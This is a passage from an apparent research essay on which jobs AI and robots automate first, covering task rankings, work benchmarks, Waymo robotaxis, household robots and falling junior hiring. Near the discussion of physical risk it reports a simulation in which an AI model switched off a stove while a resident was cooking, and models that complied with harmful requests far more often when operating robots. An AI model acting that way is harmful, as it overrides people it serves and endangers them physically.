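Some of his examples have become less convincing. He wrote that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". That stopped being true of mathematics and much AI research within the year. He also wrote that NP-complete problems, which are computing problems with no known fast general method, will probably always be hard for AI. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow the best method for one of these problems must be (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer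 science*). It is still unknown whether a fast method exists, so a weaker form of his claim may hold. His examples of law, hit songs and share prices have held up better.

The mathematical proofs contradict Narayanan's scepticism about reasoning but fit his explanation very well, because a computer can check a proof.

### Checkable answers as a guide to the order

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This works best when scoring is inexpensive, quick and accurate. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) bases its ranking on this idea.

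They had AI models rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether anyone can verify the result, whether a computer can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. If the average rating is *S*, the task's index is

(S − 1) / 9 × 100

The ranking gives a score of zero to tasks that need a body, which make up 43.9% of the tasks. It therefore doesn't measure how soon robots will learn those physical tasks.

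Data entry clerks ranked first on this index, with 76 out of 100, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56 and construction 8. Chief executives and musicians were above the median on the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues but below it on this index. AI can save a chief executive a lot of time on documents, but it can't practise running a company. The results of a merger, for example, take years to appear, people disagree about whether it succeeded, and nobody can repeatedly rerun it with different terms.

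The index rises from 37 for entry-level staff to 43 for the middle ranks, then falls to its lowest point, 34, for executives. This is the strongest evidence in the new rankings that AI will automate leadership late, but the differences are small. Each person also gets the average score of their occupation, so the figures don't show that the same kind of work becomes harder for AI to learn as people get promoted.

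Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also show that the new rankings agree mainly that manual work comes late, and agree little about office work. Across all tasks, their index has a correlation of 0.91 with the main exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues. Without the physical tasks, that correlation falls to 0.38, and the correlation with the human raters' version of the score is slightly negative.

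In the case of management, Erdil's argument is hard to separate from the one about checkable answers. Erdil takes the wide differences between managers as a sign that AI will do well at the work. But those differences may stay wide because nobody can tell quickly who is managing well, so poor managers neither improve nor lose their jobs. If so, the same lack of feedback would also slow down AI.

### Tests on real work

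All these rankings rest on judgements about descriptions of tasks. Several tests now give AI the work itself.

OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched or beat the professional 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time in December 2025. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task on the same tasks, compared with 45 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

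The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Together, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project, and were worth over $140,000. AI passes only if its finished work meets the standard a client would expect from a professional.

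The best system passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since, so the rate is probably higher now.

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The projects are longer, and many need drawings, models or video that have to fit together, so one bad part can ruin the whole project. A single test is therefore a poor basis for predicting when any occupation will be automated.

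Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client needs, which is a large part of the work in many office jobs.

### One job at a time, or all tasks at once

Every ranking assumes that AI reaches some jobs clearly before others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. It calls AI progress a crashing wave if models quickly go from failing to succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, and a rising tide if they improve gradually on nearly all tasks.

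Researchers wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text and gave them to 41 models released up to 2025. People with experience of the work judged the answers more than 60,000 times. Overall, 60% of answers were usable without editing, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

| Job family | Answers usable without editing |
|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
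| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

Repair work ranks at the top only because the test covered its paperwork and not the repairs themselves. Managers' written work was about as hard for AI as programmers' or scientists'. The gap between legal work, the hardest category, and repair paperwork, the easiest, is 19 percentage points. The leading models were gaining 8 to 10 points a year, so that gap equals about two years of progress.

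Models succeeded only slightly less often on longer tasks. If a task were ten times as long, the success rate would fall from 60% to about 53%, compared with a fall from 60% to about 34% in METR's tests of software and research tasks. Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in nearly all job families, so Mertens and colleagues describe AI's progress as a rising tide. If progress continues at the same rate, they expect the leading models to succeed at 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030.

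This suggests that AI is getting better at the written part of all desk jobs together, rather than working through them one at a time. If so, the order in which people lose work will depend more on what else each job contains and on what employers choose to do. However, each task in the test came with all the information needed, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They could not open files, use software or talk with a colleague. That leaves out much of what managers do, so the 56% applies to their memos and plans but not to their handling of people.

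Mathematics in 2026 looked more like a wave. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR found a steeper pattern because its tasks were more likely to have a definite right answer, and proofs are an extreme case of such tasks. Sudden jumps may therefore be more likely in checkable work, with slower and broader gains elsewhere. Their own data support this only weakly, since computing tasks showed nearly the same pattern as management tasks, though the judges were reading short written answers rather than running code.

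### What people hand over to agents

In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied work that people had set up AI to do. To make an AI agent do a job repeatedly, users often write a "skill", a file that explains what to do and when. Many share these files on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. From 3.8 million files collected in July 2026, Lee and colleagues kept about 888,000 that described work in enough detail. They then used software to measure how closely each description matched each O\*NET task in meaning, and averaged the results for each of 748 occupations.

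Computer programmers ranked first, followed by software testers and management analysts, who advise organisations on how to run themselves. Four kinds of manager were in the top 20, all in technical fields such as engineering or industrial production. Oral surgeons ranked last, and podiatrists, roofers and carpet installers were also near the bottom.

Frey and Osborne's ranking did not help predict which occupations have the most agent activity. Lee and colleagues compared the half of occupations with the most agent activity with those that Frey and Osborne had considered high-risk. Of the occupations in either group, a third were in both, which is about what chance would produce for two unrelated halves. The reinforcement-learning index had the highest correlation with agent activity, at 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and 0.26 for a measure of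 how people use the chatbot Claude. This is some evidence that checkable answers predict the order in which people delegate work, as well as what AI could learn in theory.

Programmers would probably have ranked first whatever AI was good at, because GitHub's users are mostly programmers. Lee and colleagues got similar results from a separate marketplace for agent skills, but its users are early adopters too. A published file also doesn't show that the agent does the job well, or that any employer relies on it.

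Agent activity rises with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that need a master's degree or more, even after allowing for how much of the work AI tools could speed up. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-paid professionals may do work that nobody can specify in advance, or that they may be able to specify it but choose not to because they have the freedom and motive to keep it for themselves. The data fit both explanations. If agent activity in these jobs catches up as agents improve, the obstacle was probably technical; otherwise, these professionals are probably protecting their own work.

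## Physical work, 2013 to 2026: from early candidate to late one

Roofers and carpet installers came near the bottom of Lee and colleagues' ranking of work that people hand to AI agents. In 2013 they would have been among the first jobs expected to be automated, along with heavy truck drivers, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 0.79 probability of automation. Skilled physical work is now the main candidate, besides leadership, to be automated last. Driving is the physical job that machines have come closest to taking over on public streets, so it gives some idea of how the automation of other physical jobs might proceed.

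### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025. A year later, it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Early in 2026, Waymo expected to pass a million a week by the end of the year, according to Quartz. It will probably miss that target.

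Waymo calculates that its cars drove more than 270 million miles by June 2026 with 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed by Sataua, cautions that the cars and software keep changing, so data from earlier years are weak evidence of how safe the present system is.

A good average also reveals little about rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways. The company then stopped driverless freeway trips in the five of its 13 service areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its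 self-driving cars*). It had also paused them in May after similar incidents. California's ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars deal safely with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Sataua.

People still do part of the work. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that remote staff helped stopped Waymo cars about four times per 100 rides in California between July and September. The cars drove 48% of their miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) concludes that companies using human drivers are still more profitable.

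### What happened to drivers

The research firm YipitData estimated that by the summer of 2026 driverless taxis took about 15% of spending on ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Darth Sahara (2026) reported these estimates in *Waymo Has Taken Up to 19% of the Taxi Market in Large US Cities*, on the Russian site iXBT.

The evidence on drivers' pay is mixed. Between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay fell by 4 to 7% in four cities with driverless taxis and rose by 1% nationally, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. But *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, by the data company Gridwise, shows that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier. Gridwise also found that the typical fee that platforms such as Uber and Lyft kept from each trip there fell from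 $3.10 to $1.64, while the typical fare stayed at $16.95. The platforms may have given up part of their share to keep their drivers. Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of driverless taxis from that of other changes in these cities. Pay and hours also don't measure how many people have stopped driving. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars.

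The threat of automation may already have affected truck drivers. Salman (2025) found that truck-driving employment and new commercial licences fell more in American areas more exposed to autonomous vehicles, while the remaining drivers worked longer hours. Salman attributes changes in drivers' behaviour to the risk they perceive. If that is right, a forecast can shrink an occupation before any machine does the work, because people avoid training for a job they expect to disappear.

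Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, thinks robots could drive most rides within 20 years (Angelo, 2026, *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*). The end of that period would be more than three decades after Frey and Osborne put driving among the first jobs to be automated.

### Robots under test

In January 2026 the robot maker Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates. Without them, the video shows that the robot did the task once, but not how often it would succeed in repeated tests.

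In September Figure published the results of a test in 30 rented homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to the Chinese outlet ifanr (2026), in *Robots Enter 30 Unfamiliar Homes and Get Straight to Work*. Figure ran the test itself, and it had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere, as Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes to Test Its Robots on Housework* explains. The result therefore shows that robots can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar house, but it doesn't show whether they can work out a new chore there.

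Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded robots on a range of tasks in February 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and move mixed goods in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable | In commercial use |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | 95% accurate, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Works in the lab |
| Fold laundry | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Works in the lab |
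| Clean a kitchen after a meal | Parts of the job only | Serious limits in the lab |
| Connect the cables inside a computer | Easily reached sockets only | Serious limits in the lab |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | A robot held the planks; a person did the screwing | Early research |
| Cook simple meals | Single steps, such as grilling meat | Early research |

Warehouses come first because their owners can arrange them around robots. Building sites change from day to day, and most robots there do a single step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

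Since then, general AI models have become much better at controlling robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model not trained for any particular robot. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of handling objects, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22% of the time, more than any of the 40 specially trained systems then listed. A model from the previous generation had succeeded less than 1% of the time with the same controls.

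Many such simulations pause while the model computes its next action. On one test of difficult routes, eight models completed 19.8% of runs safely when the simulation paused and 0.7% when it kept running. Real robots are also very slow under this kind of control. Lan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI models took about 30 minutes to do tasks with a robot arm that a person does in 20 seconds.

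*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra scored 17.5 out of 20 for handling new objects but only 8 for unseen tasks. A system trained on ten hours of demonstrations per task scored 12.5 and 4. Robots also make mistakes in planning. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) compared three planning methods on long household tasks in simulation. The best method completed 45%, and common errors included putting things in the wrong place.

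Recent forecasts for robots seldom include dates. Lan and colleagues expect robots to spread from one field to the next, with their use in each field widening only as evidence of safety builds up. AI researchers surveyed in 2023, before any of these results, gave machines an even chance of wiring a new home by 2040. Their forecast for mathematics was far too late, and if robots keep improving at the pace of the RoboDojo scores, 2040 could be too late as well.

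### Why hands lag behind wheels

Rivière and Denain point out that moving around requires less precision than handling things. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much. A robot plumber would also have to push and twist fittings without cracking them, whereas a driverless car is meant to avoid touching anything.

Robots have little recorded experience of touch and force to learn from. Language models learned from text people had already written, but nobody had recorded how hard plumbers grip a wrench. Even records of movement are scarce. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition in simulated housework whose organisers supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely. Figure reports that it now collects 2,100 hours of human behaviour every hour. In its test in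 30 homes, robots first trained on this data succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for robots that were not. The shortage of movement data could therefore end fairly soon. Force is harder to record, because a video of someone tightening a nut shows the wrist turning but not the pressure. Touch sensors in workers' gloves or robots' fingers could record it, and Amazon already uses a warehouse robot with a sense of touch.

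Robots also struggle when their surroundings vary. *HomeLoop* (2026) reports a simulation in which the AI model Gemma controlled a household robot. Of the 11 tasks it passed in one house, it failed nine in at least one other. Training on many more homes should help. Builders could also change the surroundings, as Simon suggested in 1960. For example, they could make whole bathrooms in a factory, with every pipe in the same place. That would let robots take over some plumbing in new buildings long before they could repair a leak in an old one.

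The hardware cost of each worker replaced also matters, and it depends on a robot's speed and working hours as well as its price. Suppose a robot works at a quarter of a person's speed. In a warehouse it can run 20 hours a day and do five hours' worth of human work, so 1.6 robots replace one worker on an eight-hour shift. A plumber mostly works when customers are at home, so a robot plumber might also be limited to eight hours, and replacing one plumber would then take four robots. At $130,000 each, the price Rivière and Denain give for Figure's humanoid, the hardware costs $208,000 for the warehouse worker and $520,000 for the plumber, before repairs. At $20,000, the price of a household robot from the company 1X, it costs $32,000 and $80,000. Neither robot can do a plumber's job yet. In this calculation, doubling a robot's speed saves as much as halving its price.

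A physical error, such as flooding a ceiling, can also do harm that nobody can undo, whereas a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. In seven of eight homes in the *HomeLoop* simulation, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Models are also less cautious when they control machines. In an experiment cited by Lan and colleagues, six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when operating a real robot. Limits on force, independent checks and a person on call could reduce the danger, and a robot can test a pipe under pressure before anyone relies on it. Proving that severe accidents are rare takes longer. Waymo needed many millions of miles to build its safety record and still lost its access to California's freeways.

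### Teachers and plumbers

Not all in-person work needs dexterity. Erdil notes that teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but don't need much dexterity, so he expects mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be harder to automate.

A teacher's job depends more on what parents and pupils will accept. AI can already explain fractions, but a class of eight-year-olds also needs someone to keep order, notice who is upset and make them want to try. If families decided that software and a supervisor were good enough, schools could employ fewer teachers without any advance in robotics. Plumbers are protected by the difficulty of the physical work, but few customers care who mends a pipe, so plumbers could lose work quickly once a robot can do it safely and for less. Surgeons have both kinds of protection, because the work needs skilled hands and patients want someone they trust to take responsibility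 for it.

### Plumbers or chief executives

Plumbers would outlast chief executives only if software learned to run a company before robots could work cheaply and reliably in unfamiliar buildings, and if owners and lawmakers let software do the job. Robots' low scores on unfamiliar tasks support the first condition, since plumbers face many such tasks in old houses. Running a company also requires no manual work. Once software could lead one company well, others could use copies of it within days, but replacing plumbers would mean building, selling and maintaining many robots. Early robots might not displace anyone, because American construction is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers.

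Chief executives' jobs would be automated after plumbers' only if robots kept improving quickly and either leadership stayed hard to learn or owners kept insisting on a person. One big advantage of plumbing for a machine that learns by practice is that it can find out in minutes whether a joint leaks. Chief executives don't get feedback that quickly. The recent jump in robots' test scores also makes it risky to assume that their physical skills will always improve slowly.

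Software that could run any company could run a robot maker, and would probably speed up the design and production of robots. If AI automated chief executives' work first, plumbers' work might therefore follow within years rather than decades. Robots that could fix pipes would do much less to help software lead a company.

On present evidence, repair work in old buildings seems more likely than top leadership to be the last work that machines can do. People could still lose these jobs in the reverse order, because a board can keep a human chief executive after software does most of the work, as Erdil expects, while a household has little reason to pay a plumber to supervise a robot.

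## Junior and senior staff since 2023: who loses work first

AI may take over the work of junior staff years before that of senior staff in the same occupation. The order of automation would then depend on rank as well as occupation, and the people at the top of each organisation would come last.

Most large companies that do office work have many junior employees, fewer managers and a handful of executives. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine said they expected AI to replace these people from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement".

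### The six stages of pyramid replacement

| Stage | What AI can do | What happens to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry-level work, with some supervision | The company hires fewer entry-level staff |
| 2 | Longer tasks with less supervision | Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring one level up shrinks |
| 3 | Entry-level work, better without human help | Entry-level staff go, and managers begin to lose work |
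| 4 | Most tasks of medium length | AI does almost every job |
| 5 | All office work below the top, better without senior managers | Only the top executives remain |
| 6 | Strategic decisions | Some companies have no human staff |

The process might begin with an AI system that does a junior analyst's work slightly faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Companies that ignore the system lose business to competitors, but those that dismiss all their juniors at once also suffer, because the system still has faults. Drago and Laine therefore expect most companies to hire fewer people and let their junior staff shrink through turnover.

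A company can shrink its junior staff quickly through turnover. Suppose it has 80 juniors, and a quarter of them leave or are promoted each year, so it normally hires 20. If it hires only 10 a year, it will have 70 juniors after one year and about 57 after three, without dismissing anyone. Dismissals come later, perhaps when a recession or poor results give executives a reason. Each new generation of AI can handle longer tasks, so it can do more of the work of the next rank up.

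Drago's *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an earlier version of the argument, covers only office companies with more than about 500 employees. It assumes fairly slow progress, with early systems that work at about human speed and need steering. Drago and Laine add that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical investors could delay any stage. They also expect some kinds of work to change sooner than others, even at the same rank, and senior staff to keep their jobs longer where clients pay for prestige or personal relationships. They consider the final stage the most speculative, because people may remain better than AI at long-range planning, taste and local knowledge.

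The argument depends on work getting harder for AI with each promotion. By Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, this is true only for executives, and middle managers would be at risk before juniors.

### The fall in junior hiring

The best-known evidence for the first stage comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed group of ADP's client firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They sort occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

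Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The number in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative fall, and a later version reported 16%. Both estimates adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19%. On the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

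Experienced workers in the same occupations did much better. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Comparing age groups helps to isolate the effect of AI, because a fall in demand for accounting, for example, would normally hurt accountants of all ages. It doesn't rule out a general hiring slowdown as the cause, since a slowdown hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job.

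Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks from those where it mostly helps people do them. Where AI did more of the tasks, by one standard deviation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect weakened with age. Greater use of AI as a helper had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher growth among workers over 40.

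In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger look at which firms use AI, rather than which occupations it could affect. They collected LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, and 10,433 firms had. Over the six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend.

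To isolate the effect of AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior and senior staff at the same firm in the same quarter, so a fall in the firm's sales could explain the result only if it affected juniors more than seniors. They also allowed for changes in how each industry treated the two groups over time, and still found that junior employment fell by about 9% relative to senior employment. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopting firms' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones.

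Both papers attribute the decline mainly to reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave. Silicon Canals describes a Census Bureau paper from April 2026 that uses government records to estimate that early-career employment was 12% lower after ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer people.

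So far, this evidence fits only Drago and Laine's first stage. In ADP's records, total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

Junior employment at adopting firms started falling in the first quarter of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do few junior jobs reliably. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon, though they can't test this directly with their data. If they are right, forecasts of automation reduced employment before the automation was feasible, as Salman suggested for truck drivers, and hiring could recover wherever firms overestimated AI.

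Other events could also explain the timing. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap when they left out computer occupations or technology firms. They also found almost no change when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, they measured that sensitivity with data from before 2020, which mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may have missed some of the effect on office work.

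The pandemic boom explains part of the fall. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued after interest rates started to fall, so neither the boom nor high rates can easily explain it.

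Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Graduates do most of the highly exposed work, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9. In another sample of firms, it fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. AI may also be especially good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

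Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler propose remote work as a cause of the fall in juniors' share of new hires. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners from a distance, and the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do at home. *The Broken Ladder* (2026) analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Considered separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often becomes undetectable.

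Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from payroll records. Adjusting for remote work reduces their gap only from 18 points to 15, and they find slower growth even in exposed jobs that people can't do at home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job advertisements. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why young people fared worst in jobs where AI does tasks rather than helps with them. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on employment, and their data stop in 2025.

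The strongest evidence against AI as the main cause comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations, to official employment records. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. Even the largest effect consistent with the data would explain only about a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of jobs. The paper also rules out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2%. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites a study by Bick and colleagues that also found no fall in employment from firms' use of AI in the United States or Europe.

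The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work, so they are weak evidence about 2026. They also can't rule out hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, because an employer can stop hiring juniors without giving anyone a chatbot. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild a company's operations around AI, which may be why Hosseini and Lichtinger found an effect at adopting firms.

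Pay has not fallen either. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davis that finds employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have held up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed young workers. A large fall in demand for these workers should eventually reduce their pay, so steady pay is some evidence against a large effect of AI. But employers are slow to cut wages, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares.

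The size of the American effect is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 points less than in the least exposed fifth in ADP's records, but only 2 points less in a national Census survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their estimates within firms now depend more on the choice of method.

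AI has probably reduced junior hiring in American office work, since the gap between junior and senior staff keeps widening and is largest in jobs where AI does the tasks. None of these studies can establish how much of the fall AI caused.

### Experience or leadership

Senior staff are partly protected because they already have jobs. A company can stop hiring and keep its existing employees, which avoids severance pay and bad publicity. But employers also seem to want experience itself. Otherwise, experienced people would have as much trouble as beginners when they looked for a new job in an exposed occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring of older workers did not drop as it did for beginners, and the starting pay of older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

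One likely reason is that beginners have had little time to build tacit knowledge, the kind nobody wrote down. They arrive with knowledge from courses and textbooks, much of which AI has also learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. They found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers held up after they controlled for education.

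Their score for tacit knowledge includes required work experience as well as coaching people and resolving conflicts, so it can't separate the value of experience from the value of leading people. Hosseini and Lichtinger's senior category has the same problem, since a job can be senior because it involves solving hard technical problems or managing a team.

Other evidence suggests that experience protects senior staff more than managing people does. Workers aged 31 to 34 in the most exposed occupations have kept up with their peers almost as well as people in their forties, though many of them presumably manage nobody. Schaal's index adds a little support because management ranks as highly exposed on it, even though better-paid work generally needs more tacit knowledge.

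Some senior people may also keep their jobs because they take responsibility for the work. A client may want a named lawyer to approve a contract and answer for mistakes, even if AI drafted it. But if one partner can approve the work of AI that replaces ten colleagues, only the partner's job is protected.

AI could also make experience less valuable. In several experiments, it helped inexperienced workers most on a given task, which should let juniors take on more senior work. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupations, especially into IT support and office work. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs at firms that adopted AI. For now, employers seem more willing to hand junior tasks to AI than to let juniors use it to do senior work.

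### Software engineers

In software engineering, AI is taking over coding, the task that beginners used to learn on. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing. Anthropic's engineers increasingly tell AI what to build and then review the result themselves.

Experience can protect engineers' jobs even if they have no human staff to lead. An engineer who directs ten AI agents does some of a manager's work, such as dividing up tasks and checking results, but doesn't have to settle quarrels or persuade the agents to stay at the company. The engineer mainly needs to know what to ask for and to recognise a bad answer. For example, a program may pass every test and still fail when a million people use it at once, and an engineer who has seen that happen is more likely to notice the danger.

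Senior engineers may not stay protected for long. Code is easy to check automatically, so AI can get plenty of practice at finding faults in it. If AI becomes a more reliable reviewer than senior engineers, companies will need far fewer of them too.

ADP Research found that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. AI is unlikely to have caused much of that decline, because in 2023 it scored only 4.4% on a standard test of software engineering problems, though it reached 71.7% in 2024. More likely causes are the end of the pandemic boom and a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting the whole cost of software development at once.

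Software development is also one of the occupations best suited to remote work. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback and wrote better code, with the largest gains among younger and newer staff. A company that switches to remote work may therefore have less reason to hire beginners, regardless of AI. In Denmark, early-career jobs in software development fell, but again no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

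Software is a poor occupation for measuring how many jobs AI has eliminated, because many other things changed at the same time. It is more useful for studying how the work itself has changed. Junior engineers used to contribute by writing and debugging simple code, which was also how they became senior engineers.

### Who becomes senior if nobody hires juniors

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, called the idea of replacing junior staff with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because ten years later nobody would have learned anything. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark and models the problem.

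In their model, companies have a fixed number of tasks, which juniors and seniors can both do, though seniors do more of them. Each year some juniors leave, and some of those who stay have learned enough to become seniors. In the long run, the number of new seniors has to equal the number of seniors who leave, which gives

juniors per senior = *d*ₛ / ((1 − *d*ⱼ) × *q*)

where *d*ₛ and *d*ⱼ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and *q* is a junior's chance of learning enough to qualify in a year. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave, and *q* is 5%, there are 2.5 juniors for each senior.

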